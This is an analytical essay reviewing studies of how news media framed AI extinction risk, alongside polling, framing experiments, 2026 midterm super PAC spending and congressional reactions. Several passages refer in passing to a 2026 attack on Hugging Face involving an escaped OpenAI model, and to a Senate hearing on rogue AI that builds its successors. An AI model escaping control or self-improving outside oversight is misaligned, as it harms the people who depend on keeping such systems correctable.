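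How common extinction coverage appears also depends on which articles it is compared with. Suppose a newspaper publishes 1,000 articles in a month, of which 50 mention AI, ten describe some danger from it and one discusses extinction. Extinction then appears in 10 per cent of the articles on AI's dangers, 2 per cent of the articles on AI and 0.1 per cent of all articles. A critic who says extinction coverage is common and an editor who says it is rare can both cite a correct figure. If the newspaper publishes six times as many AI articles of every kind the next month, the first two percentages stay the same, but readers see six extinction stories instead of one.

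### Business first, 1986 to 2022

One of the longer counts, by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft research director who had signed the open letter of 2015, covers The New York Times from 1986 to 2016. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) reports that they found the coverage optimistic overall, with growing concern in later years. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) adds that part of this concern was about losing control of AI. Loss of control is the extinction-risk movement's central theme, so some version of its argument was reaching the newspaper's readers years before ChatGPT.

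Chuan and colleagues sampled 399 articles published in five American newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018. Business was the main topic of 143 articles, threats of 34 and science fiction of 15, or just under 4 per cent. Few studies have counted science fiction at all, but this one counted main topics, which are not quite the same as frames. An article about factory jobs that opens with the Terminator would not count as science fiction, because its main topic is jobs, though a feature about robot films could. The coders also rated how specifically each article described AI's risks, and found threats to human existence among the vaguest and misuse and job losses among the most specific.

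European research suggests the same. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen examined British coverage in *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018). According to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024), the study raised concerns that companies' views dominated and that activists, academics and the public got less attention. A 2022 German study is titled *Everything, but hardly any science fiction*.

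Coverage did become more critical before ChatGPT, but the criticism was mostly about risks other than extinction. In *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, Nguyen and Hekman (2022) used software to sort 3,098 articles from The New York Times, The Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo, and found that the tone became more critical over time. They searched for surveillance, biased data, cyber-attacks and disinformation, but not extinction, so their result can't show that extinction was becoming more prominent. A few reporters wrote much of the material. Cade Metz alone wrote more than 200 of the articles, so one reporter's habits can affect a total that seems to describe the whole press.

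*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) gives the most detailed picture of the last year before ChatGPT. Three trained students coded 208 articles published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022, and their agreement generally exceeded 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha. Benefits dominated in 46 per cent of the articles and costs in 37 per cent. Just over half mentioned AI's technical shortcomings, a quarter mentioned bias or inequality, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The coders also found more disappointment with AI than hype about it.

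The favourable balance depends heavily on one newspaper. The Wall Street Journal, which is written for business readers, supplied 100 of the 208 articles, and benefits dominated in 58 of those 100. In the other 108, costs dominated in 50 and benefits in 37. Sources mattered even more, with 71 per cent of articles stressing benefits when reporters cited only people invested in the AI product under discussion, compared with 12 per cent when they cited no such people. Activists appeared in just eight articles, seven of which stressed costs.

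### After ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues compared AI coverage on 18 of the world's most visited English-language news sites in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They left out subscription sites because collecting paywalled articles is technically difficult and raises legal and ethical questions. The sample of 5,846 articles included coverage from tabloids such as the Daily Mail and The Sun, and from five Indian sites. In their summary, they describe a tenfold rise in attention, but their monthly averages rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold. Some outlets had barely covered AI before the release. Only about 1 per cent of Fox News's articles in the sample came from the first six months.

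The study used "frame" as linguists do, for the kind of situation a sentence describes. In each of 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI, software labelled the situation, such as a warning, along with who gave it and what it was about. The share of articles with at least one label related to danger rose from 37.7 per cent before the launch to 44.8 per cent after it. AI coverage as a whole also grew sharply, so the number of such articles rose from about 300 to about 2,260.

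Those labels also cover crime, weapons and deception, so they would pick up an article about AI helping the police to catch thieves. To check how often AI itself was the source of the danger, two people read 400 of the labelled sentences. They judged that it was in about a third of the sentences from before ChatGPT and about two-thirds of those from afterwards. Much of the increase came from mentions of specific abuses such as fraud. Most of the rest came from vague talk of "AI risks", which roughly doubled to between 28 and 31 per cent of the labelled sentences, depending on the reader. Some of those writers may have meant extinction, but the sentences don't make that clear.

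The closest measure of how often the press covers extinction risk is the number of articles that mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks. That number rose from 15 to 100, but their share of all articles stayed at about 1.9 per cent. The measure is rough because a reporter can write about extinction without using the term. The sample ends on 31 May 2023, one day after Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of the AI companies signed the statement on extinction, so it includes the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google but almost none of the reaction to that statement.

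### Extinction among the other risks

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) has the broadest count for the period after that statement. The researchers searched a database of world news for English-language articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024, and managed to download 42,853 from national news outlets in 27 countries. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick out the 16,312 articles that reported a negative effect of AI and to sort the effects by type. The second column of figures below uses all the downloaded articles as the denominator, assuming that the articles GPT-4o excluded mentioned none of these risks.

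| Risk | Share of articles reporting a negative effect | Share of all downloaded articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% | 19.3% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% | 12.5% |
| Cognitive, such as relying too much on AI | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| Existential | 7.2% | 2.8% |
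| Environmental | 1.9% | 0.7% |

Existential risk ranks fifth of the six categories, and its two percentages are both accurate but measure different things. The category is broad, covering a loss of control that leads to war as well as human extinction. Allaham and colleagues started with a list of risks drawn from government and company policies. Existential risk wasn't on it, so they added the category by hand after reading what journalists had written.

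The ranking is less certain than its decimal places make it look. Two of the researchers coded 1,060 of the reported effects and agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.97. GPT-4o matched their coding much less well, scoring 0.60 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. The study therefore kept only the six categories, out of 12, in which GPT-4o found at least 70 per cent of the cases the researchers had marked. A risk in one of the six excluded categories could have ranked above or below extinction.

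Privacy appeared in 13.6 per cent of the articles reporting a negative effect and discrimination in 13.0 per cent, each nearly twice the share for existential risk. Extinction stories may have distracted the press from AI ethics, as critics argue, but ethics still received a good deal of coverage. No count can show how much more it would otherwise have received. The critics have a stronger case on the environment, because existential risk appeared in almost four times as many articles as AI's use of energy, water and minerals.

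An article can also cover a rival cause without using the rival-causes frame. For example, a report on biased hiring software may never mention extinction. To count the frame, coders would have to identify articles that present other causes as competing with extinction risk, and the figures above don't separate those out.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets

Brennen and his co-authors found that right-leaning British outlets in 2018 stressed economics, national security and investment, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination, biased algorithms and privacy. A later study of British headlines about ChatGPT and AI found no strong political divide.

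In the 27-country study, existential risk appeared in 9.1 per cent of the articles on negative effects in right-leaning outlets and 6.8 per cent of those in left-leaning ones. Part of this gap may be regional, because existential risk had one of its highest shares in Europe, at 9.0 per cent, and right-leaning articles in the European sample outnumbered left-leaning ones by almost five to one. The figures also do not distinguish articles that take the danger seriously from those that mock it.

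*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, by the same three researchers, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, compares 7,893 articles from 69 American outlets, using political ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. The table shows the outlets rated furthest left and furthest right.

| Risk | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misuse by malicious people | 36.2% | 43.1% |
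| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

The examples explain the surprising third row, which combines all coverage of discrimination even though left- and right-leaning outlets disagreed about who the victims were. Right-leaning outlets wrote about discrimination against conservatives and about an image generator that portrayed America's founders as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial-recognition match.

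Extinction has no row because the researchers placed it in a wider category with ordinary failures of AI systems. Within that category, Allaham and colleagues quote right-leaning outlets on AI that might "annihilate" humankind and left-leaning ones on ChatGPT's flimsy safeguards, but they did not count how often each kind of example appeared. The sample also includes only about 460 articles from right-leaning outlets and leaves out newspapers that charge for access.

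Together, the two studies offer modest evidence that, up to October 2024, the right-leaning press gave extinction at least as much space as the left-leaning press did. The New York Post's and Daily Caller's attacks on "doomsday" campaigners in 2026 therefore look like a change, although those outlets may have been mocking the idea all along.

### Whether doom dominates

Counts of articles from before ChatGPT support the view that AI news was mostly about business and often favourable. They conflict with the complaint that doom dominates coverage, but most such complaints date from 2023 or later, when coverage had changed. By then, almost half the articles on free news sites used some language of danger. Very few of those articles could be shown to be about extinction, and counting every warning about AI fraud as a sign of doom would overstate the number.

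Articles on a topic can leave a strong impression even if they are a small share of all AI news. The number of articles mentioning AGI rose more than sixfold in the Ryazanov sample, and readers notice that increase rather than the share. Counting articles also gives a magazine cover the same weight as a paragraph deep inside a business section. Weiss-Blatt's objections to the most prominent stories of 2023 could have been right even if thousands of reports on chip sales and office software appeared in the same months.

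The two kinds of coverage may also come from the same sources. Business people were the most common sources in American AI news, and they usually made it more cheerful. In May 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies signed a warning about extinction. Reporters who kept quoting these executives would then have reported their fears as well as their sales pitches, while relying on companies as much as before.

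João Magalhães and Rik Smit offer another way to reconcile the two views. They studied The New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they concluded that journalists mostly treated AI as a "mediated technological drama", in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over a technology that will arrive whatever anyone does. Comparisons with nuclear weapons were common in all three newspapers, but an article on a company's plans could contain one and still count as business news. Magalhães also argues that journalists served the interests of big technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable, because this left little room for people who wanted to refuse it. The study is a close reading of how newspapers write about AI and doesn't measure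 how often they write this way.

### Pictures, donors and autumn 2026

Science fiction is probably more common in AI news than the text of the articles suggests. Ryazanov and colleagues collected headlines and text but no pictures, so their software would have missed the picture of the Terminator that the BBC ran with its Cambridge story. Much of the press's use of science fiction has been in photographs and film stills, and counting those would take a separate study.

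Anthis and colleagues used software to group words that newspapers used in similar ways across 371,312 articles from January 2018 to June 2024. They labelled one group "Dystopia", and the words closest to its centre included several spellings of "science fiction". In another group, labelled "X-risk Campaigns", "doomsday" was near "autonomous weapons". HuffPost UK had mixed up those two subjects in 2012, and newspapers evidently still linked them closely years later. But word groups can't show whether a reporter was using science fiction to explain a danger or to dismiss it.

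None of these studies reports how often journalists explain the fear of extinction by pointing to donors. Weiss-Blatt's claim that they rarely did so in 2023 is therefore untested, as is the impression that they have done it much more often since Politico's investigation. Counting this frame by searching for funders' names would be hard. An article about malaria nets may mention Open Philanthropy, while one about "billionaire-backed" advisers may name no funder. Because Open Philanthropy changed its name in November 2025, a search for the old name would also falsely suggest a sudden drop in interest. Coders would have to read the articles and mark those that offer the money as a reason people hold the belief.

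The newest articles in any of these samples date from October 2024, before David Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex", the attack on Hugging Face, Jacob Coxon's resignation and the White House campaign against effective altruism. The donor frame was prominent in the best-known stories of autumn 2026, but the samples are too old to show whether it was also common in the rest of the news.

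## Effects on public opinion, elections and law

Counts of articles show what readers could have seen, but not whether anyone changed their mind or their vote. If people who read a lot about AI are more afraid of it, the articles may have frightened them. But frightened people may also seek out articles, and an event such as the attack on Hugging Face can produce both the fear and the coverage. Researchers can separate these possibilities in an experiment by choosing at random who reads what. However, they can't randomly assign people to see Terminator pictures for ten years, or observe what Congress would have done if the coverage had been different.

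### Killer robots and emotion-reading software

The best-known test of whether films shape opinion on AI is a 2018 study of autonomous weapons by the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, who summarised it for Good Authority, a political science site. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen, and what they thought of weapons that choose their own targets. Half answered the film questions first, so that they had the films in mind when asked about the weapons. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" affected people's answers.

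Neither the name nor the reminder of the films had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first, but this held only for the keenest fans.

The link between viewing and opposition is a correlation, since people were not randomly assigned to watch science fiction and fans may differ from other people in many ways. The order of the questions was random, so the extra opposition among fans who had just thought about films is better evidence that fiction affects judgement. However, that evidence comes from a small part of the sample, and Young and Carpenter call the effect strong in their summary without giving its size. When asked to explain their opposition, most people gave moral or tactical reasons, and few mentioned science fiction.

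An earlier survey by Carpenter also found that the phrase "killer robots" didn't change how many people supported a campaign for a ban, but she thought it affected how the media covered the campaign. If she is right, a frightening name may interest editors even if it doesn't persuade readers.

Films don't have to make people more fearful. The psychologist Appel and his co-authors found that participants who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role came away with a clearer understanding of humanoids than those who watched a different film. The researchers argue that science fiction gives meaning to technologies that people would otherwise find disconcerting.

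The closest test of news framing from those years is a master's thesis, *From Skynet to Siri* (Obozintsev, 2018). Obozintsev edited a New York Times article about software that reads people's emotions into four versions. One described benefits, such as better medical treatment. A "Pandora's box" version warned that insurers might raise fees for customers who seemed depressed, and that employers might punish bored staff. A third included both sets of claims, and the fourth included neither. In March 2018, students at an American university each read one version and answered questions about AI, including how worried they were that it could threaten the human race. The thesis reports 176 participants, though its test statistics imply about 184.

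The warnings had no significant effect on fear, worry or opinions. The only significant result was that students who read both the benefits and the warnings felt more hopeful and enthusiastic. Obozintsev suggests that admitting the dangers made the benefits more believable. But she ran 36 tests, three on each of 12 measures, and chance alone would produce about two significant results at the usual threshold, so a single one is weak evidence.

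Her experiment is weak evidence about extinction coverage, because the students read about an insurer that knows its customers' moods, not about the end of humanity. Their answers when she asked what AI brought to mind are more revealing. Most described a threat to humanity, whichever version they had read, and some wrote "Robot apocalypse" or named *The Terminator*, though those who named the film didn't necessarily believe its story could happen. The students may have absorbed these ideas years earlier, in which case one more article would make little difference.

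### Articles that do change minds

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used texts much closer to the ones critics complain about. They gave 97 Americans extracts from three published articles about catastrophic risks from AI, one of which suggested that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. After reading them, participants took a less favourable view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing than before.

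The researchers measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real change with how well they fit no change. The ratio was about 147,000 to 1 for the effect on society and 37 to 1 for safety testing. The result was inconclusive for the fear that people might lose control of AI, the subject closest to the extinction argument.

The finding on society is more reliable because participants answered the same question before and after reading. On safety testing, they answered different questions before and after, in a fixed order, so the later questions may themselves have prompted more doubt. A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence that opinions changed, not the size of the change. Participants answered straight after reading, so the results don't show whether the change lasted.

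The researchers' main experiment is relevant to Nirit Weiss-Blatt's 2023 advice that reporters stop writing as if AI had human motives. Another 718 people read neutral explanations of AI, some with phrases such as "how they think" and some without. The wording made little or no difference to their opinions. Careful language may still be more accurate, but readers seem to react mainly to an article's claims. This fits the experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, in which extinction headlines slightly raised people's estimates of what AI could do.

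A longer argument may have a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk that included a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the risk from advanced AI developed without restraint rose from 50 to 70 per cent, and afterwards 96 per cent agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who already knew the subject changed their views less. But people who choose to attend a talk about extinction aren't typical, as their starting estimate of 50 per cent shows, and the survey had no similar audience at a different talk for comparison.

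Nobody seems to have run an equivalent experiment on coverage of donor influence, although it would be simple. Researchers could show everyone the same warning, tell a random half that a billionaire had paid for the work behind it, and compare how many people in each half believed it. They could also introduce the speaker as a researcher to one group and a "doomer" to another. David Sacks and the White House acted as if such labels discredit a warning. They may be right, but the labels might also draw attention to the warning.

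### "Could", "likely" and "within ten years"

Pollsters have asked about AI and extinction since 2023, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. That year, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found that about three-quarters of American voters believed AI could eventually threaten the human race. Far fewer Americans were worried when other researchers asked how likely extinction was by a certain date. In autumn 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, which is sympathetic to the movement, reproduced the newest figure, from David Shor of the polling firm Blue Rose Research.

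| When | Statement | Share of Americans who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race | 76% of voters |
| 2023 | Extinction caused by AI is at least moderately likely in the next 50 years | 22% |
| 2023 | Extinction caused by AI is at least moderately likely in the next 10 years | 9% |
| Autumn 2026 | It is very or somewhat likely that AI could pose a threat to humanity's survival | 64% of voters |

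The 76 and 64 per cent figures come from different pollsters who used different wording, so the fall doesn't show that voters became calmer. Shor's post paraphrases his question and doesn't give the sample size. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in 20 could reasonably agree with the phrase "likely that AI could", so the 64 per cent includes many people who don't expect a catastrophe.

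Concern about losing control of AI seems to have changed little in the first years after ChatGPT. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) put it at around 60 per cent in various polls and found no strong evidence that fear of existential risk was growing. Internet searches for "AI extinction" also stayed very low through the pause letter, the one-sentence statement and the British summit. If extinction stories had been steadily frightening the public since 2023, the polls should have shown concern rising. The stories may still have kept concern from falling as people got used to chatbots.

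The rival-causes argument has more public support than its place in the news might suggest. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 26 per cent of people disagreed with the one-sentence statement on extinction. Among them, 36 per cent said other priorities mattered more, the most common reason, and many named climate change. Only 23 per cent of those who disagreed rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. About 9 per cent of the public therefore volunteered some version of the rival-causes argument. The statement's wording encouraged this answer, because people had to rank the danger against others.

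Public opinion of effective altruism is harder to establish. *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism*, another set of studies by Rethink Priorities, a research group close to the movement, measured how much people liked various names and ideas. In a British sample of about 1,200, "AI safety" scored 6.00 on a seven-point scale, "effective giving" 5.65 and "longtermism" 4.75. The researchers estimated that 78 per cent of people would rate AI safety above longtermism. Longtermism also came last in an American sample, whether people saw the name, a description or both.

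These results suggest that critics who link the fear of AI to longtermism are associating a popular cause with an unpopular one. But people can like a phrase without trusting the movement it names. When participants rated the names alone, the researchers told them they needn't have heard of the terms, so the studies can't show how many people knew what effective altruism was, or whether the White House campaign of 2026 changed anyone's opinion of it.

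### Twenty-second out of 39

Many voters worried about AI but cared more about other issues. In Shor's poll, 64 per cent of voters thought AI likely to threaten humanity's survival, and 80 per cent expected it to cause widespread job losses within ten years. But when asked where AI ranked among the issues that mattered to voters, Shor said 22nd out of 39, about level with crime.

The Argument, a political magazine, found the same gap in a poll. Only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and a quarter thought humanity could go extinct but didn't rank AI as important. The magazine's data director, Lakshya Jain, argued that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives.

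Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*, published earlier the same year, appears to contradict Shor. It reported that polling by his own firm, Blue Rose Research, showed AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. Both can be true, because an issue in 22nd place still ranks above 17 others. The firm's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) found that voters saw AI and the cost of living as one threat from a system already rigged for the elite, and that 79 per cent worried that the government had no plan for the loss of whole industries. Voters with these concerns could rank AI highly without thinking about extinction.

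Shor also reported that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week that autumn as in the whole previous year. That is the strongest sign in any of these polls that the news moved the public, since the previous year included the attack on Hugging Face. But his figures can't isolate the cause, because Jacob Coxon's resignation post, statements by company heads and the president's attacks all became news within days of each other. The week's rise may also have been modest if the previous year's was small.

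Campaigners have studied the gap in order to close it. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for advocacy groups and a campaign agency, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. This design forces people to choose between messages, whereas an ordinary poll lets them call every message important.

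Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last of six themes overall, behind weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The researchers attribute its low ranking to several habits of mind, including avoiding thoughts of one's own death. They note that people respond more to dangers they can picture in their own lives, and that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until news in August 2025 of suicides linked to chatbots.

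The test measured which messages people preferred, not whether reading one changed their opinion or led them to sign a petition. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about losing their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, which complicates the advice to talk about jobs.

The attack on Hugging Face gave campaigners an example of harm more serious than lost jobs but less extreme than human extinction. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, then describing the escaped OpenAI model, and leaving catastrophe until last. That order worked with both sexes and both political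 camps. Focus groups are too small to measure national opinion, but these results show why a campaign that fears extinction might spend most of its time on other issues.

### Money in the midterms

The November 2026 midterm elections were the first in which both sides of the argument over AI had large political funds. Most of the money went through super PACs, which may spend without limit for or against candidates as long as they don't coordinate with any candidate. HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter, summarised The Intercept's analysis of the federal spending records shortly before the vote.

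Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wanted one national set of AI rules in place of state laws. Critics said this meant, in practice, stopping states from enforcing their own. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave it $25 million, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each. Public First, founded a few months later by two former members of Congress, one from each party, wanted companies to disclose more about their most advanced models and opposed any ban on state laws. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and his company, Anthropic, reportedly gave $20 million to a non-profit linked to the group, on condition that none of it be spent on elections.

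Reporters could therefore write about donor influence on both sides, and one who covered only the people who fear extinction would leave out the president of OpenAI, a donor on the other side. Each group of donors also had a business interest in the rules it wanted.

Published totals differ because they count different things.

| Total | Whose money | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $125m | Leading the Future's whole network | Money raised in the second half of 2025, by its own account |
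| $50.3m | Leading the Future's main fund | Money it reported raising directly to the federal election authorities |
| $50.7m | Both AI networks | Spending on the 2026 primaries |
| $250m | Crypto and AI super PACs | Spending on the midterms as a whole |
| $391m | Companies in crypto, online betting and Big Tech | Corporate spending on the midterms, counted in late October |

The fourth figure comes from *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). White puts crypto's share at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI. By 26 October the two main AI networks had spent about $59 million on the primaries and the general election combined. Late spending or smaller funds, such as the one Sacks had started, could account for the rest.

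The most expensive contest for the AI networks was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Its network spent about $8.2 million opposing him, while Public First's network spent about $13.2 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June, with 35 per cent of the vote to Lasher's 39.1 per cent when most of the votes had been counted.

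Leading the Future could claim a victory, but it isn't clear that money decided the race. Bores had more AI money behind him than against him. Lasher had the support of the governor, the retiring congressman and Michael Bloomberg, whose allies' super PAC added $10 million. Many observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by letting him run as an opponent of the AI industry, and he said they had "served to elevate the issue of AI". There is no way to tell whether the advertisements hurt him more than they helped him.

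Both networks then spent much less. By late October Leading the Future had $34 million in the bank but had put $7.4 million into the general election, less than a third of it in competitive races. Public First had spent $1.1 million. Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Intercept that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". His explanation concerns data centres and electricity bills rather than extinction. Spending records don't show whether the advertisements followed the message tests and stuck to jobs, children and data centres, which would require a count of the advertisements' subjects.

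White writes that candidates backed by crypto and AI super PACs won every safe race, but that most of the money the PACs spent on competitive races went to losers. Crypto super PACs account for much of that result. They spent tens of millions of dollars to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate, and he won. Fairshake, the largest of them, backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but in only 10 of the 18 close races. A fund that mostly backs favourites will have a high win rate, and so look powerful, even if its spending changes no votes.

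The elections are weak evidence that press coverage of extinction risk swayed voters. An issue ranked 22nd can decide a close race, but the winning candidates had also talked about prices, health care and the president, and nobody has shown that a warning about superintelligence caused a seat to change hands.

### Six members of Congress in a conference room

Lawmakers' reactions are easier to observe than voters' because lawmakers hold hearings, sign bills and take meetings. Nate Soares, the co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told New York magazine's Intelligencer that he used to fight for lawmakers' attention. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from autumn 2026, Soares describes a meeting in Washington with one representative that others joined. About six came through, asking "How much time do we have?" and "What do we do?" It seemed to him that they were asking such questions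 for the first time.

Soares's account is specific and fits other signs, although he had an interest in reporting that demand for his views was rising, and six members are about 1 per cent of Congress. According to Mowshowitz, Soares's book had already persuaded Representative Greg Casar that AI could cause extinction, so Casar was ready to react when the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's post came. This is a better example of persuasion than any poll in this period because it links one text to one lawmaker. It also shows that a book can prepare someone to respond to much later news, an effect no single-session experiment could detect.

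That autumn a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI. Its witnesses included the president of METR, which had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher. Tenobrus, a pseudonymous commentator, watched it all and was "incredibly encouraged". He reported that the senators knew the details of the attack, worried about AI systems that build their successors, and wanted new laws and tougher liability for developers. One asked whether Congress should simply ban such self-improvement. But he added that they didn't necessarily go as far as discussing extinction.

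The attack itself is the obvious alternative explanation for this interest. Josh Hawley, a conservative senator from Missouri, brought a slide about it to the hearing. California's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about it. Ted Lieu had cited it in July when he introduced his AI Kill Switch Act, more than six weeks before Coxon resigned. A legislator could have done the same after reading OpenAI's own account of the attack, without ever seeing a frightening magazine cover.

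Most legislators learned of the attack from the press, so the effect of the incident can't be separated from the effect of the coverage. They might have reacted differently if the press had framed the same facts another way. Senators might have called for better passwords if reporters had presented the break-in as an ordinary hacking case, or asked who funded METR if the coverage had focused on that.

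Anger about data centres also pushed politicians towards regulation, because it gave both parties a reason to be seen confronting AI companies. Someone who opposes a data centre over electricity prices can support a strict safety bill without believing that AI will kill anyone. Lobbying mostly worked against regulation. In May, Sacks stopped an executive order with a phone call, which shows how a private conversation can cancel any effect that months of coverage may have had. Because lobbying can offset coverage, an unchanged law doesn't prove that the coverage had no effect.

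Researchers have rarely tried to separate such influences. Carpenter, in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, notes that few studies have used observational data to examine the link between popular culture and global policy. She interviewed leading campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons and attended their main events to see how science fiction entered the debate. A similar study of AI policy could compare legislators' diaries and draft bills from before and after a major story, and check whether legislators from districts without a data-centre dispute reacted in the same way. It would also have to allow for influence in the other direction, since hearings and senators' remarks produce news.

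The movement may not need to win over most voters to change the law. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when the public ranks an issue low, elites and institutions mainly decide the outcome. They think this favours the technology lobby and is a reason to mobilise the public. But it also means that six worried members of Congress, or the six others who questioned grants for AI safety research in a 2023 letter, can matter more than the 64 per cent of voters who told a pollster that AI could threaten humanity's survival.
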